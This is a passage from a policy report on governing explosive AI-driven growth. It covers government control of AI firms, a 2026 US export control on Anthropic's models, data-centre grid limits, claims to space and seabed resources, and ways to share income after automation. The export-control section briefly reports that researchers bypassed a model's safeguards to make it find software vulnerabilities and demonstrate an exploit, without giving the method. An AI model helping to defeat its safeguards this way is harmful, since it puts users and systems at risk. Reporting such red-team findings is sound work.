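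Public equity stakes bring in revenue but may give little control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had already promised. It did not take a board seat. A government could keep such shares or pass them on to citizens, but it would have to negotiate voting rights to influence how the company used its factories.

In an emergency, the US president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of others. The Act also lets the government pay for new capacity through loans and purchase commitments. It defines "national defence" broadly, to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president could probably put government orders for chips or transformers first.

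The Act does not let a president simply take over a company. Its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Congress must also renew most of the Act periodically. The Act's wording fits an order for chips much better than a demand that a company hand over its AI model.

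In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies or factories, but the Constitution would require fair compensation. If investors already expected explosive growth, that compensation would reflect their expectations.

Several governments could instead build a project together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries and companies would pool resources in a single civilian project. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues for a European version because the EU cannot rely on foreign companies or on regulation alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership among countries other than the United States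 and China, to keep them from becoming dependent on either. A joint project would give its members more say over the models, but it would still have to buy chips from the same few suppliers.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a way to share the gains from AGI without creating a new state project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people around the world could buy their shares. Governments would set rules for responsible development, strengthen corporate governance and reduce the risk of expropriation. They could add international agreements where feasible. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that foreign governments could invest too, so they would profit if the leading company succeeded and have less reason to race against it.

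Bostrom describes the present system as an imperfect version of this model and says he is not strongly convinced that the model is best. The model's main advantage is that it relies on property rights, which people already understand and courts already enforce. A dangerous project would also need the consent of both the company and its host government, whereas a state project needs only the government's. However, the more valuable the company became, the more its host government would gain by breaking its promises to foreign shareholders. Shares also give their holders a claim on profits but no right to use the technology. In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign access to two AI models within hours.

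### The export control on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos was available only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. An American official confirmed the order to Bloomberg, whose article *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented.

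Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept little from an attacker who could use another model. But Anthropic ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

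The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

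Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the security concern but calls the legal reasoning novel. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department also used a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

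On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and public access to Fable returned the next day. The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic had by then added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to models, dedicated staff and significant compute for testing and research. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common standard for judging such safeguard failures. These measures may improve safety, but a small competitor could not easily match them.

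At the government's request, but without an export order, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In an economy growing explosively, the government's choice of customers could determine which companies grew. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

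In November the Commerce Department took the more conventional approach of regulating chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

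National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if the centre later takes on such a customer. The United States therefore keeps some control over chips after selling them, but relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers.

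### The Texas grid pause

A state government can slow AI without regulating models. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the grid operator ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any could proceed. Developers had to disclose who owned each project, how much power and water it would use, and what public money it expected. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) also reports that an order of 10 June had already directed data centres to pay for the electrical infrastructure they needed, so that households would not bear the cost.

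The legal basis was Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of June 2025. It imposed disclosure duties on users of 75 megawatts or more and set rules for reducing their consumption (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Troutman Pepper Locke expects the commission to seek wider powers when the legislature meets in January 2027. ERCOT had to ask for an exception to its own deadlines to carry out the August order.

On 21 September Abbott also stopped the state environmental agency from issuing permits to data centres, and the agency resumed issuing them by 16 November. Some news reports then said the freeze was over, but National Law Review had found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December. In an economy that doubled every year, output elsewhere would have grown by about a quarter between 3 August and 28 November.

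The Texas pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or to data centres that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A grid pause can protect households, but it can also strengthen the largest companies, because it favours companies that already have a connection or can afford to build power stations.

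Local resistance extends beyond Texas. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* also reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data centre applications. Companies can still move elsewhere, as Binder argues, but only to places with spare power.

### Concentration or dispersion

Concentration makes oversight easier. Inspectors can visit ten data centres more easily than ten thousand. If a few companies hold all the advanced chips, a government can impose the same delay on each of them, and none falls behind the others by complying. Bostrom made a related argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, before he proposed open global investment. He warns that sharing source code and research could make competition so close that no developer could win while using safety measures that slowed it down.

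Concentration also makes abuse worse. If one organisation controlled most chips, robots and power stations, its customers could not switch to another supplier and its workers could not stop production by leaving. In the worst case, its leaders could use that control to seize the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

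Nationalisation would end the race between companies in one country but might intensify the race between countries. One contributor to *Should we nationalize AI development* thinks it could still reduce racing overall if the government invited talented people from every nation and publicly committed to how it would use AGI. But other governments would have to believe this commitment, and the project would have no independent owner to hold the government to it.

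The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Oversight is easier with fewer sites to inspect, but those sites can still depend on many independent people who could refuse to cooperate with abuse. For example, a few large data centres could have several owners, outside inspectors and customers with a legal right of access. The conflict remains when one user could do enormous harm. If a model could help anyone build a weapon, a government would have to restrict its use however many people owned it.

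Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. A government that has licensed too many data centres can close some, but one that has let a single company take over most automated production may no longer be able to break it up. This is a reason to keep several suppliers of chips, robots and power from the start. With models, the harder mistake to correct is spreading them too widely, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

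## Claims to space, the seabed and other unowned resources

Unlike chips, factories and power stations, most of the sunlight and minerals that automated industry could use have no owner, because hardly anyone has been able to reach them at a profit.

### When worthless resources become valuable

The right to collect a resource can become valuable as the cost of collecting it falls. Suppose a tonne of lunar ice would sell for $1,000 in space but costs $16,000 to mine. If that cost is never expected to fall, the right to mine the ice is worth nothing. If automation halves the cost every year, mining breaks even after four years and makes a profit of $500 a tonne after five. A company that foresees this has a reason to claim the ice before mining it is profitable.

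Orbits have already reached this point, because satellites can collide and their radio signals can interfere. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

Claims to the deep seabed may come next. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, covers about 4.5 million square kilometres and holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of potato-sized nodules, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Robots could also build floating solar farms on the high seas, the waters outside any country's jurisdiction.

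Lunar and asteroid material would probably be most useful in space at first, since bringing it to Earth is expensive. The largest unclaimed resource is sunlight, of which the Earth intercepts only about half a billionth. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two billionths, which is too high for a planet of the Earth's size and distance from the Sun.) Industry would have to move into space to use much more sunlight, because of the heat limit on Earth.

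### Owning a place and owning what comes out of it

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds more than a hundred countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Article I lets all states explore and use space without discrimination, and requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Under Article II, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means (United Nations, 2002). These rules also constrain companies, because Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

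The treaty does not specify who owns material that a company has removed. The United States compares it to fish from the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the ocean. Critics reply that mining is appropriation "by any other means", or that Article I requires miners to share the benefits. The comparison is also imperfect because fish stocks can recover, whereas a company could mine a small asteroid until nothing was left, without ever claiming to own it.

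The Moon Agreement of 1979 deals directly with resources, both on the Moon and elsewhere in the Solar System apart from the Earth. Article 11 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and forbids anyone to own resources "in place". Parties must set up an international regime once mining is "about to become feasible". The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. It is unclear whether a company could own what it mined before such a regime existed. The agreement has had only 17 parties since Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

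A US law of 2015 took the opposite approach, entitling American citizens and companies to possess, use and sell the space resources they recover, subject to the country's international obligations. The law states that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting space resources is not inherently national appropriation. More than 50 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not. The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones", in which countries notify one another of their activities and coordinate to avoid harmful interference.

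These zones give no title to land, but a country that kept machines at a good site for decades could control that site in practice. It would still own the machines under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. Article IX requires it to consult other countries about potentially harmful interference, but not to get their consent. A country could also leave the treaty on one year's notice.

### The seabed dispute

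The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the high seas differently from the seabed below them. Countries may build installations on the high seas but may not claim the water. The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the convention calls "the Area", makes up about 54% of the ocean, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, the convention also covers extracted material. Under Article 137, nobody can acquire rights to minerals from the Area except under the convention's rules.

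The International Seabed Authority (ISA) administers these rules for its 171 member states and the European Union. It has granted exploration contracts but has never authorised commercial mining. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the ISA has been working on a mining code since 2000 and that negotiations will continue into 2027. More than 45 states now want a moratorium (dpa-AFX, *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026).

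The United States never joined the convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the government license American citizens and companies to mine the same seabed, but disclaims American sovereignty over it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. On 21 January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time.

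The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for American permission to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that two of the company's other subsidiaries, based in Nauru and Tonga, hold ISA exploration contracts for parts of this area.

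The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea after it began investigating whether they were complying with their contracts. On 18 July 2026 the chamber unanimously ordered the ISA to give them the information they had requested and to follow due process, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports. The order did not settle whether American permits are lawful. The same month, the ISA's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract because the company had met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

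ISA members are still considering whether to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, supports asking for one and accuses the United States of placing its own law above international law. China has an interest in the existing system because it sponsors more ISA exploration contracts than any other country.

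Two conservation groups have sued NOAA for withholding documents that they say the 1980 act required it to publish. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their case. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's permit decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

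A clear rule on extracted minerals has not prevented a conflict, because a powerful country never accepted it. The Legal 500 warns that even if the company has an American permit, other countries could apply international law against it in their own courts. ISA members that buy or process metals therefore have some influence over whether unilateral mining is profitable.

### Could a country become dominant by claiming space?

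In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that a country could use a temporary technological, economic or military lead to take most of the Solar System's resources. If enough raw materials were available, capturing all the Sun's energy could multiply output by about a billion. Whoever controlled that energy would dominate economically even if nobody on Earth had lost anything. Russia is a modest precedent, since it still benefits from territory it acquired between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology.

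Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of unowned resources. Other countries might foresee the danger and insist on a proportional share. But the leading country might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, or the first to arrive might be able to keep others out.

The answer affects the leader's eventual share of world output, which is

(0.6 + *sR*) / (1 + *R*)

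where *s* is its share of the new resources and *R* is the output they produce as a multiple of the old economy's output. If *s* is 60%, its share stays at 60% however large *R* becomes. If *s* is 90%, its share rises to 75% when the new resources produce as much as the old economy and to 87% when they produce ten times as much. It then approaches 90%.

Proportional claims would still matter, because they could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson imagines a country that reaches 90% of world output through better technology. Other countries would normally catch up once it approached the limits of technology, but they could not if it had already taken 90% of the Solar System. In this case the main policy question is when countries may make permanent claims, and it would be better to wait until such a lead had faded.

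If the leader could take more than its proportional share, a much smaller lead would be dangerous. A country with 60% of output produces 1.5 times as much as the rest of the world, and one with 90% produces nine times as much. To go from the first ratio to the second, the leader's space industry would need to complete about 2.6 more doublings than its rivals' industry. That would take a head start of about two years and seven months if the industry doubled every year, or less than three months if it doubled every month.

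However, this ratio would last only if the rivals never grew faster than the leader and could not interfere. Starting from today's energy use, an economy would need about 44 doublings to use all the Sun's output, which would give the rivals a long time to copy technology, reinvest more or threaten the leader's equipment. The 90% outcome is possible, but a head start alone would not guarantee it, and the leader would probably have to exclude its rivals from the best sites early on.

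*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that clear rules would help, because other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if an exclusive claim plainly broke international law. At present, a leading country could say that it was only using space and owned only what it extracted.

Settlement beyond the Solar System is far more speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that spacecraft could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe towards every one of these galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would, in theory, take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. The probes could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade, but most of the galaxies only after 30 billion years. The energy estimate doesn't include slowing the probes down, and nobody knows how to build a one-kilogram machine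 that could start a civilisation. If such settlement were possible, and if settlers could defend a star system more easily than others could attack it, the first claims might last indefinitely. That possibility is a reason not to let anyone launch such probes before countries have agreed on rules, but it is a poor basis for writing detailed rules now.

### Five ways to allocate a lunar site

A hypothetical crater near the Moon's south pole has ice below and almost constant sunlight on its rim. It would be worth $100 billion, after mining costs, to the country that could use it best. Four countries can reach it.

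| Rule | Efficiency | Fairness | Enforcement | Incentive to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | The site comes into use early, but rivals waste money on speed | Favours countries that are already ahead | The holder guards its own site | Very strong |
| Auction with shared revenue | The best user normally wins | All countries receive money, but only rich ones gain control | A common body must collect payment and protect the winner | Weak |
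| Equal national shares | Good if countries can lease out their shares | Equal between countries but not between people | Strong countries must respect weak ones' shares | Weak |
| Moratorium | Nobody gains from the site | Keeps latecomers' chances open | Mining is visible but may be hard to stop | Weak until the end approaches |
| Use rights that expire | Good for sunlight, poor for ice | Latecomers get another chance | Someone must make the holder leave | Moderate, and repeated at each renewal |

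Under a first-possession rule, four equally capable countries would each have a one-in-four chance of winning a site worth $100 billion. Each could justify spending up to $25 billion to arrive first, so together they could spend the site's entire value. They would also be tempted to skip safety tests.

An auction would turn most of that wasted money into revenue. If the site were worth $80 billion to the second-best user, the winner would pay about that much, or roughly $10 for every person on Earth. But if only one country could reach the Moon, it could pay almost nothing. A minimum price or a royalty on what the winner extracts would help. In Davidson's scenario, a country with 60% of world output might also outbid everyone for every site, so an auction would need a limit on how much one country and its companies could win.

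Equal national shares would give each of the UN's 193 members about $520 million from the site. That is more than $40,000 per person in Nauru and about 35 cents per person in India. Dividing the revenue by population would be fairer to individuals, but small countries would have less reason to agree. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates satellite frequencies, already reserves some frequencies and orbital positions for every member country.

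Antarctica is the best precedent for a moratorium. A 1991 protocol bans mining there, and countries have kept to it, but mining in Antarctica has never been profitable. Explosive growth would make restraint more expensive. If investors could earn 100% a year elsewhere, each year's delay would halve the present value of a lunar site. Countries would also build up their fleets to move in as soon as the ban ended.

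Expiring rights are already common for orbits. A country that registers a satellite network with the ITU generally gets priority over later applicants, but it must start using the frequencies within seven years. ISA contracts for seabed exploration last 15 years and can be extended. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 30,000-fold in that time, so such a right would be close to permanent ownership. Terms would need to be much shorter, but holders would then have less reason to build anything durable.

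Expiring rights would suit sunlight and orbits, because using them does not deplete them. A holder of expiring rights to ice or metal would try to extract everything before the term ended, so an auction with a royalty and a limit on each country's holdings would work better for those resources. A short moratorium could give countries time to agree on these rules. All of these measures would require the strongest country's consent or enough pressure from other countries, which would have the most influence while the strongest country still needed their chips, launch sites or markets.

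## Who would receive the income, and how it could be shared

Most people own little of the chips, factories and land that would gain value in an industrial explosion. They live on wages, a pension or a relative's wages. Whether they would benefit from explosive growth depends on what happens to wages and whether they receive other income.

### How automation moves income from workers to owners

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. A taxi company that buys another car needs another driver, so if every company buys cars, drivers' pay rises and each additional car earns less. If the cars drive themselves, they become substitutes for drivers. Each new car then competes with the drivers, and the fare goes to the car's owner.

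The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, the capital owners' share of income falls as machines accumulate, because the return on machines, relative to wages, falls by a larger factor than the number of machines rises. If it is above 1, the owners' share grows. Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Historically, capital owners in rich countries have received between 20 and 40% of income, although their share of American business income outside farming recently reached 44%.

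*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains how labour became scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and populations grew until wages were just enough to live on. Industry could then build machines much faster than the population grew, which made labour scarce, and output and wages in the leading countries rose about 20-fold. Korinek writes output after AGI as *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *A* is technology, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is the AI and robots that do the same work. Because *M* can keep growing, human labour would no longer be scarce.

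Total wages can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. If output grows tenfold and the labour share falls from 60% to 12%, workers' income doubles to $120 and owners' income rises to $880. If the labour share falls to 3% instead, workers' income halves to $30 and owners' income rises to $970. Total wages stay the same if the share falls to 6%.

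Workers whose wages double can buy twice as many goods, so they gain in absolute terms. But they lose relative to owners whose incomes grow faster, and who can then outbid them for anything in fixed supply, such as a house in a good location. If wages halve, workers lose in both ways. Governments might tolerate a relative loss for some time, but an absolute loss could leave people unable to pay for food and housing even though the economy is richer than ever.

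### When wages would rise or collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. The tasks are complements, so the economy needs all of them.

At first automation raises wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Beyond a certain point, however, the tasks that only people can do no longer employ all the displaced workers, and some have to compete directly with machines. Wages then drop to the cost of having a machine do the same work, even though some tasks still require people. Building more machines makes labour scarcer relative to machines, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

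In the long run, wages depend on the hardest tasks. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be and enough of them are very difficult, but they eventually collapse if too few are. If there is a maximum difficulty, as the brain's limited computing power suggests, machines eventually become able to do even the hardest tasks, and wages collapse however much people save.

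Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the first, automation continues at its historical pace, and output and wages grow much as they did over the past century. In the second and third, machines become able to do everything within 20 years and within five years respectively. Growth is then up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, so wages collapse and then recover once enough capital has accumulated. Workers in this last case would need support for some years but not permanently. A government might not be able to tell at the time which case it was in.

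The $30,000 robot in Binder's example shows roughly how low wages could fall. Suppose it lasts five years and works around the clock. If investors require a return of 5% a year, the owner has to earn about $7,500 a year from it, or 86 cents an hour. If investors could earn 100% a year elsewhere, as they might during an industrial explosion, the owner would need about $4 an hour. Employers would have little reason to pay a person much more for the same work. Electricity, repairs and computing would raise these figures. However, $4 might buy more than it does now, because robots would make many goods cheaper.

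In extensions of the model, a shortage of minerals or other fixed resources makes the decline in wages worse, while automated research raises the income of both workers and owners. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled can earn more and more while most people's wages fall.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Some work might keep its value because a person does it. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. If society reserves enough of them for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Ben Thompson suggests in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that essays and podcasts by people could become more valuable because communities can form around them. He admits that this may be wishful thinking.

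Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines a person who gets 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and 1 − e^(−*L*) from human services, where *K* and *L* are the amounts consumed. Machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, but each additional machine-made good adds less than the last. If *L* stays at 1, human services take about 12% of spending when *K* is 2, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. A weak preference for human services can therefore produce a very high labour share if everything else becomes plentiful.

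Trammell doubts that everything else would become plentiful. Natural beaches, patented products and scarce minerals would also stay limited. Armies, lawyers and advertisers each compete with rivals, so those who pay for them may never feel they have bought enough. People's time is limited too, and an evening at a concert by human musicians could mean missing far better entertainment by machines.

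His formula also assumes that nobody invents new machine-made goods. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Nobody else could sell exactly the same drink, but competitors developed many others. Trammell concludes that demand for human services would probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it.

The comparison with soda is loose, because parents may not accept any substitute for a human carer, and a law can require a human judge. Trammell notes that wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of American GDP, but teaching and care employ far more people and might also keep some of their value. A high labour share would still not help most workers if the money went mainly to a few famous performers. Wages could also rise while the labour share approached zero, because people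 can gain from trading with machines that outnumber them, just as Italians gain from trading with the rest of the world.

### Which owners would receive the rest

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, examine where the income would go. In their model, production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI software can supply the thinking. Physical capital includes computers and robots. They consider three scenarios:

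- **AI remains a tool.** Human thinking limits production, so workers keep a stable share of income. Income from AI software rises at first and then becomes unimportant.
- **AI fully automates some essential tasks.** Output rises further and inequality may stay high for longer. Workers move to the remaining tasks, where their pay rises, and the shares of income eventually settle as they do when AI is only a tool.
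- **AI automates all essential tasks.** The labour share approaches zero. So does the share of AI software, because its owners can copy it onto any suitable computer almost immediately. Computers and robots take longer to build, so nearly all income ends up with their owners.

This is why Growiec and colleagues expect that only policies that reach the owners of computers and robots would reduce inequality permanently. A charge on the use of AI models might work well at first, but it would bring in a shrinking share of income as software became abundant.

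The prediction depends on software becoming abundant. The model leaves out market structure, so it does not show what would happen if secrecy or exclusive contracts kept good software scarce. It also leaves out land and energy, whose owners would gain if either ran short before robots did. A more reliable conclusion is that a lasting policy has to apply to the owners of whatever is scarce, and nobody can be sure yet what that will be.

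Ownership is already far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures concentration on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals half the average difference between the amounts held by two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount. If a tenth of the population owned everything in equal shares, it would be 0.9.

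Growiec and colleagues give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, all taken from Trammell and Patel. The income figure looks low, since the OECD's measure before taxes and transfers is about 0.5. Trammell and Patel's essay originally gave 0.83 for wealth. Their figure for shares is their own estimate, based on data in which the richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares and the poorer half own 1%.

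### A spiral of inequality, and the replies

Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when additional capital raised wages and lowered returns, but expect him to be right once machines can replace workers.

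If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. It would probably go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would gain little from automation. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality could then keep growing. If two equal fortunes grow by 20% and 15% a year, the first will be about 3.6 times as large as the second after 30 years. Small investors cannot easily buy shares in private companies, which now account for 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

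Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labour share can approach zero only under extreme conditions, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grows without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on capital to always cover depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year that savers might demand. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. Capital owners' share of income might therefore settle at 60 or 70%. Albrecht adds that taxing capital while production still needs workers would lower wages.

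Under full automation, however, capital could earn the return investors need. Trammell and Patel cite depreciation of 30% a year for AI chips, so investors would need a return of roughly 35%. In Binder's calculation, capital could almost double every year. Albrecht's objection is stronger while people still do important work, or once land and energy run short, so his middle case is the better guide to the period before full automation. Trammell and Patel describe what could follow it.

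One reader of their essay thought AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, would end up owning most capital. Growiec and colleagues also consider this possibility. Inequality among people might then fall, but only because they would all be sharing a shrinking part of the economy.

### What the job market shows so far

The evidence as of late 2026 is thin. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September that AI's economic effects had been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They also cite Minniti and colleagues (2025), who found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI have lost ground, but they have not found widespread job losses.

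These findings cannot show which of Korinek and Suh's cases will occur. In their model, automation can raise wages until shortly before they collapse, so a healthy job market would not rule out a collapse. A poor job market for young people does not prove that a wage collapse has begun either, since firms may be hiring less because borrowing is expensive.

### Five ways to share the income

| Scheme | What people receive | Who pays | When it must start | How it can fail |
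|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The same regular cash payment for everyone | Taxpayers | Before wages collapse | The payment falls behind growth, or a government cuts it |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and the income from them | Companies that issue shares, or a state that buys them | Before share prices reflect explosive growth | People sell their shares, or hold the wrong ones |
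| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, from resource income, taxes or company shares | Years or decades ahead | The government spends the fund or keeps the dividends |
| Windfall clause | Donations | Companies with enormous profits | Before any company earns them | Companies change the terms, or other firms earn the profits |
| Robot and compute permits | A dividend from permit sales | Firms that build robots and data centres | Before firms have built most of them | The state issues too many, or production moves elsewhere |

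A **universal basic income** is the quickest to set up. A payment of $1,000 a month to every American would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of GDP. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would cost just over 1% of GDP. But people might need the money before that growth arrived.

People receiving a fixed payment would also fall further behind as the economy grew. If the economy doubled every year, a payment left unchanged for two years would lose three quarters of its value relative to average income. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to income from capital. Trials of basic income have found limited effects on how much people work and some improvement in well-being, but no country has introduced a permanent one. Trials in ordinary economies also cannot show what would happen if most people depended on the payment and could no longer defend it by striking.

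**Universal basic capital** gives people an ownership stake in productive assets, so their income grows with the economy without a yearly decision by parliament. It is the only policy in Growiec and colleagues' survey that makes ownership more equal, not just the income from it. They argue that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these stakes. When Russia privatised state industry in the 1990s, many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group gained control of much of the country's industry.

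The United States already has a very small version. A 2025 law gives every child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000, invested in an index fund. At a 7% annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18. An index fund would also exclude the private companies that Trammell and Patel expect to grow fastest. A government that waited until shares had risen tenfold would need ten times as much money to buy the same stake.

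A **sovereign wealth fund** holds assets on behalf of the public. Alaska set one up in 1976 and deposits at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in it. The fund is worth about $80 billion, and each eligible resident received a $1,000 dividend in 2025. But the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state now also uses the fund's earnings to pay for public services.

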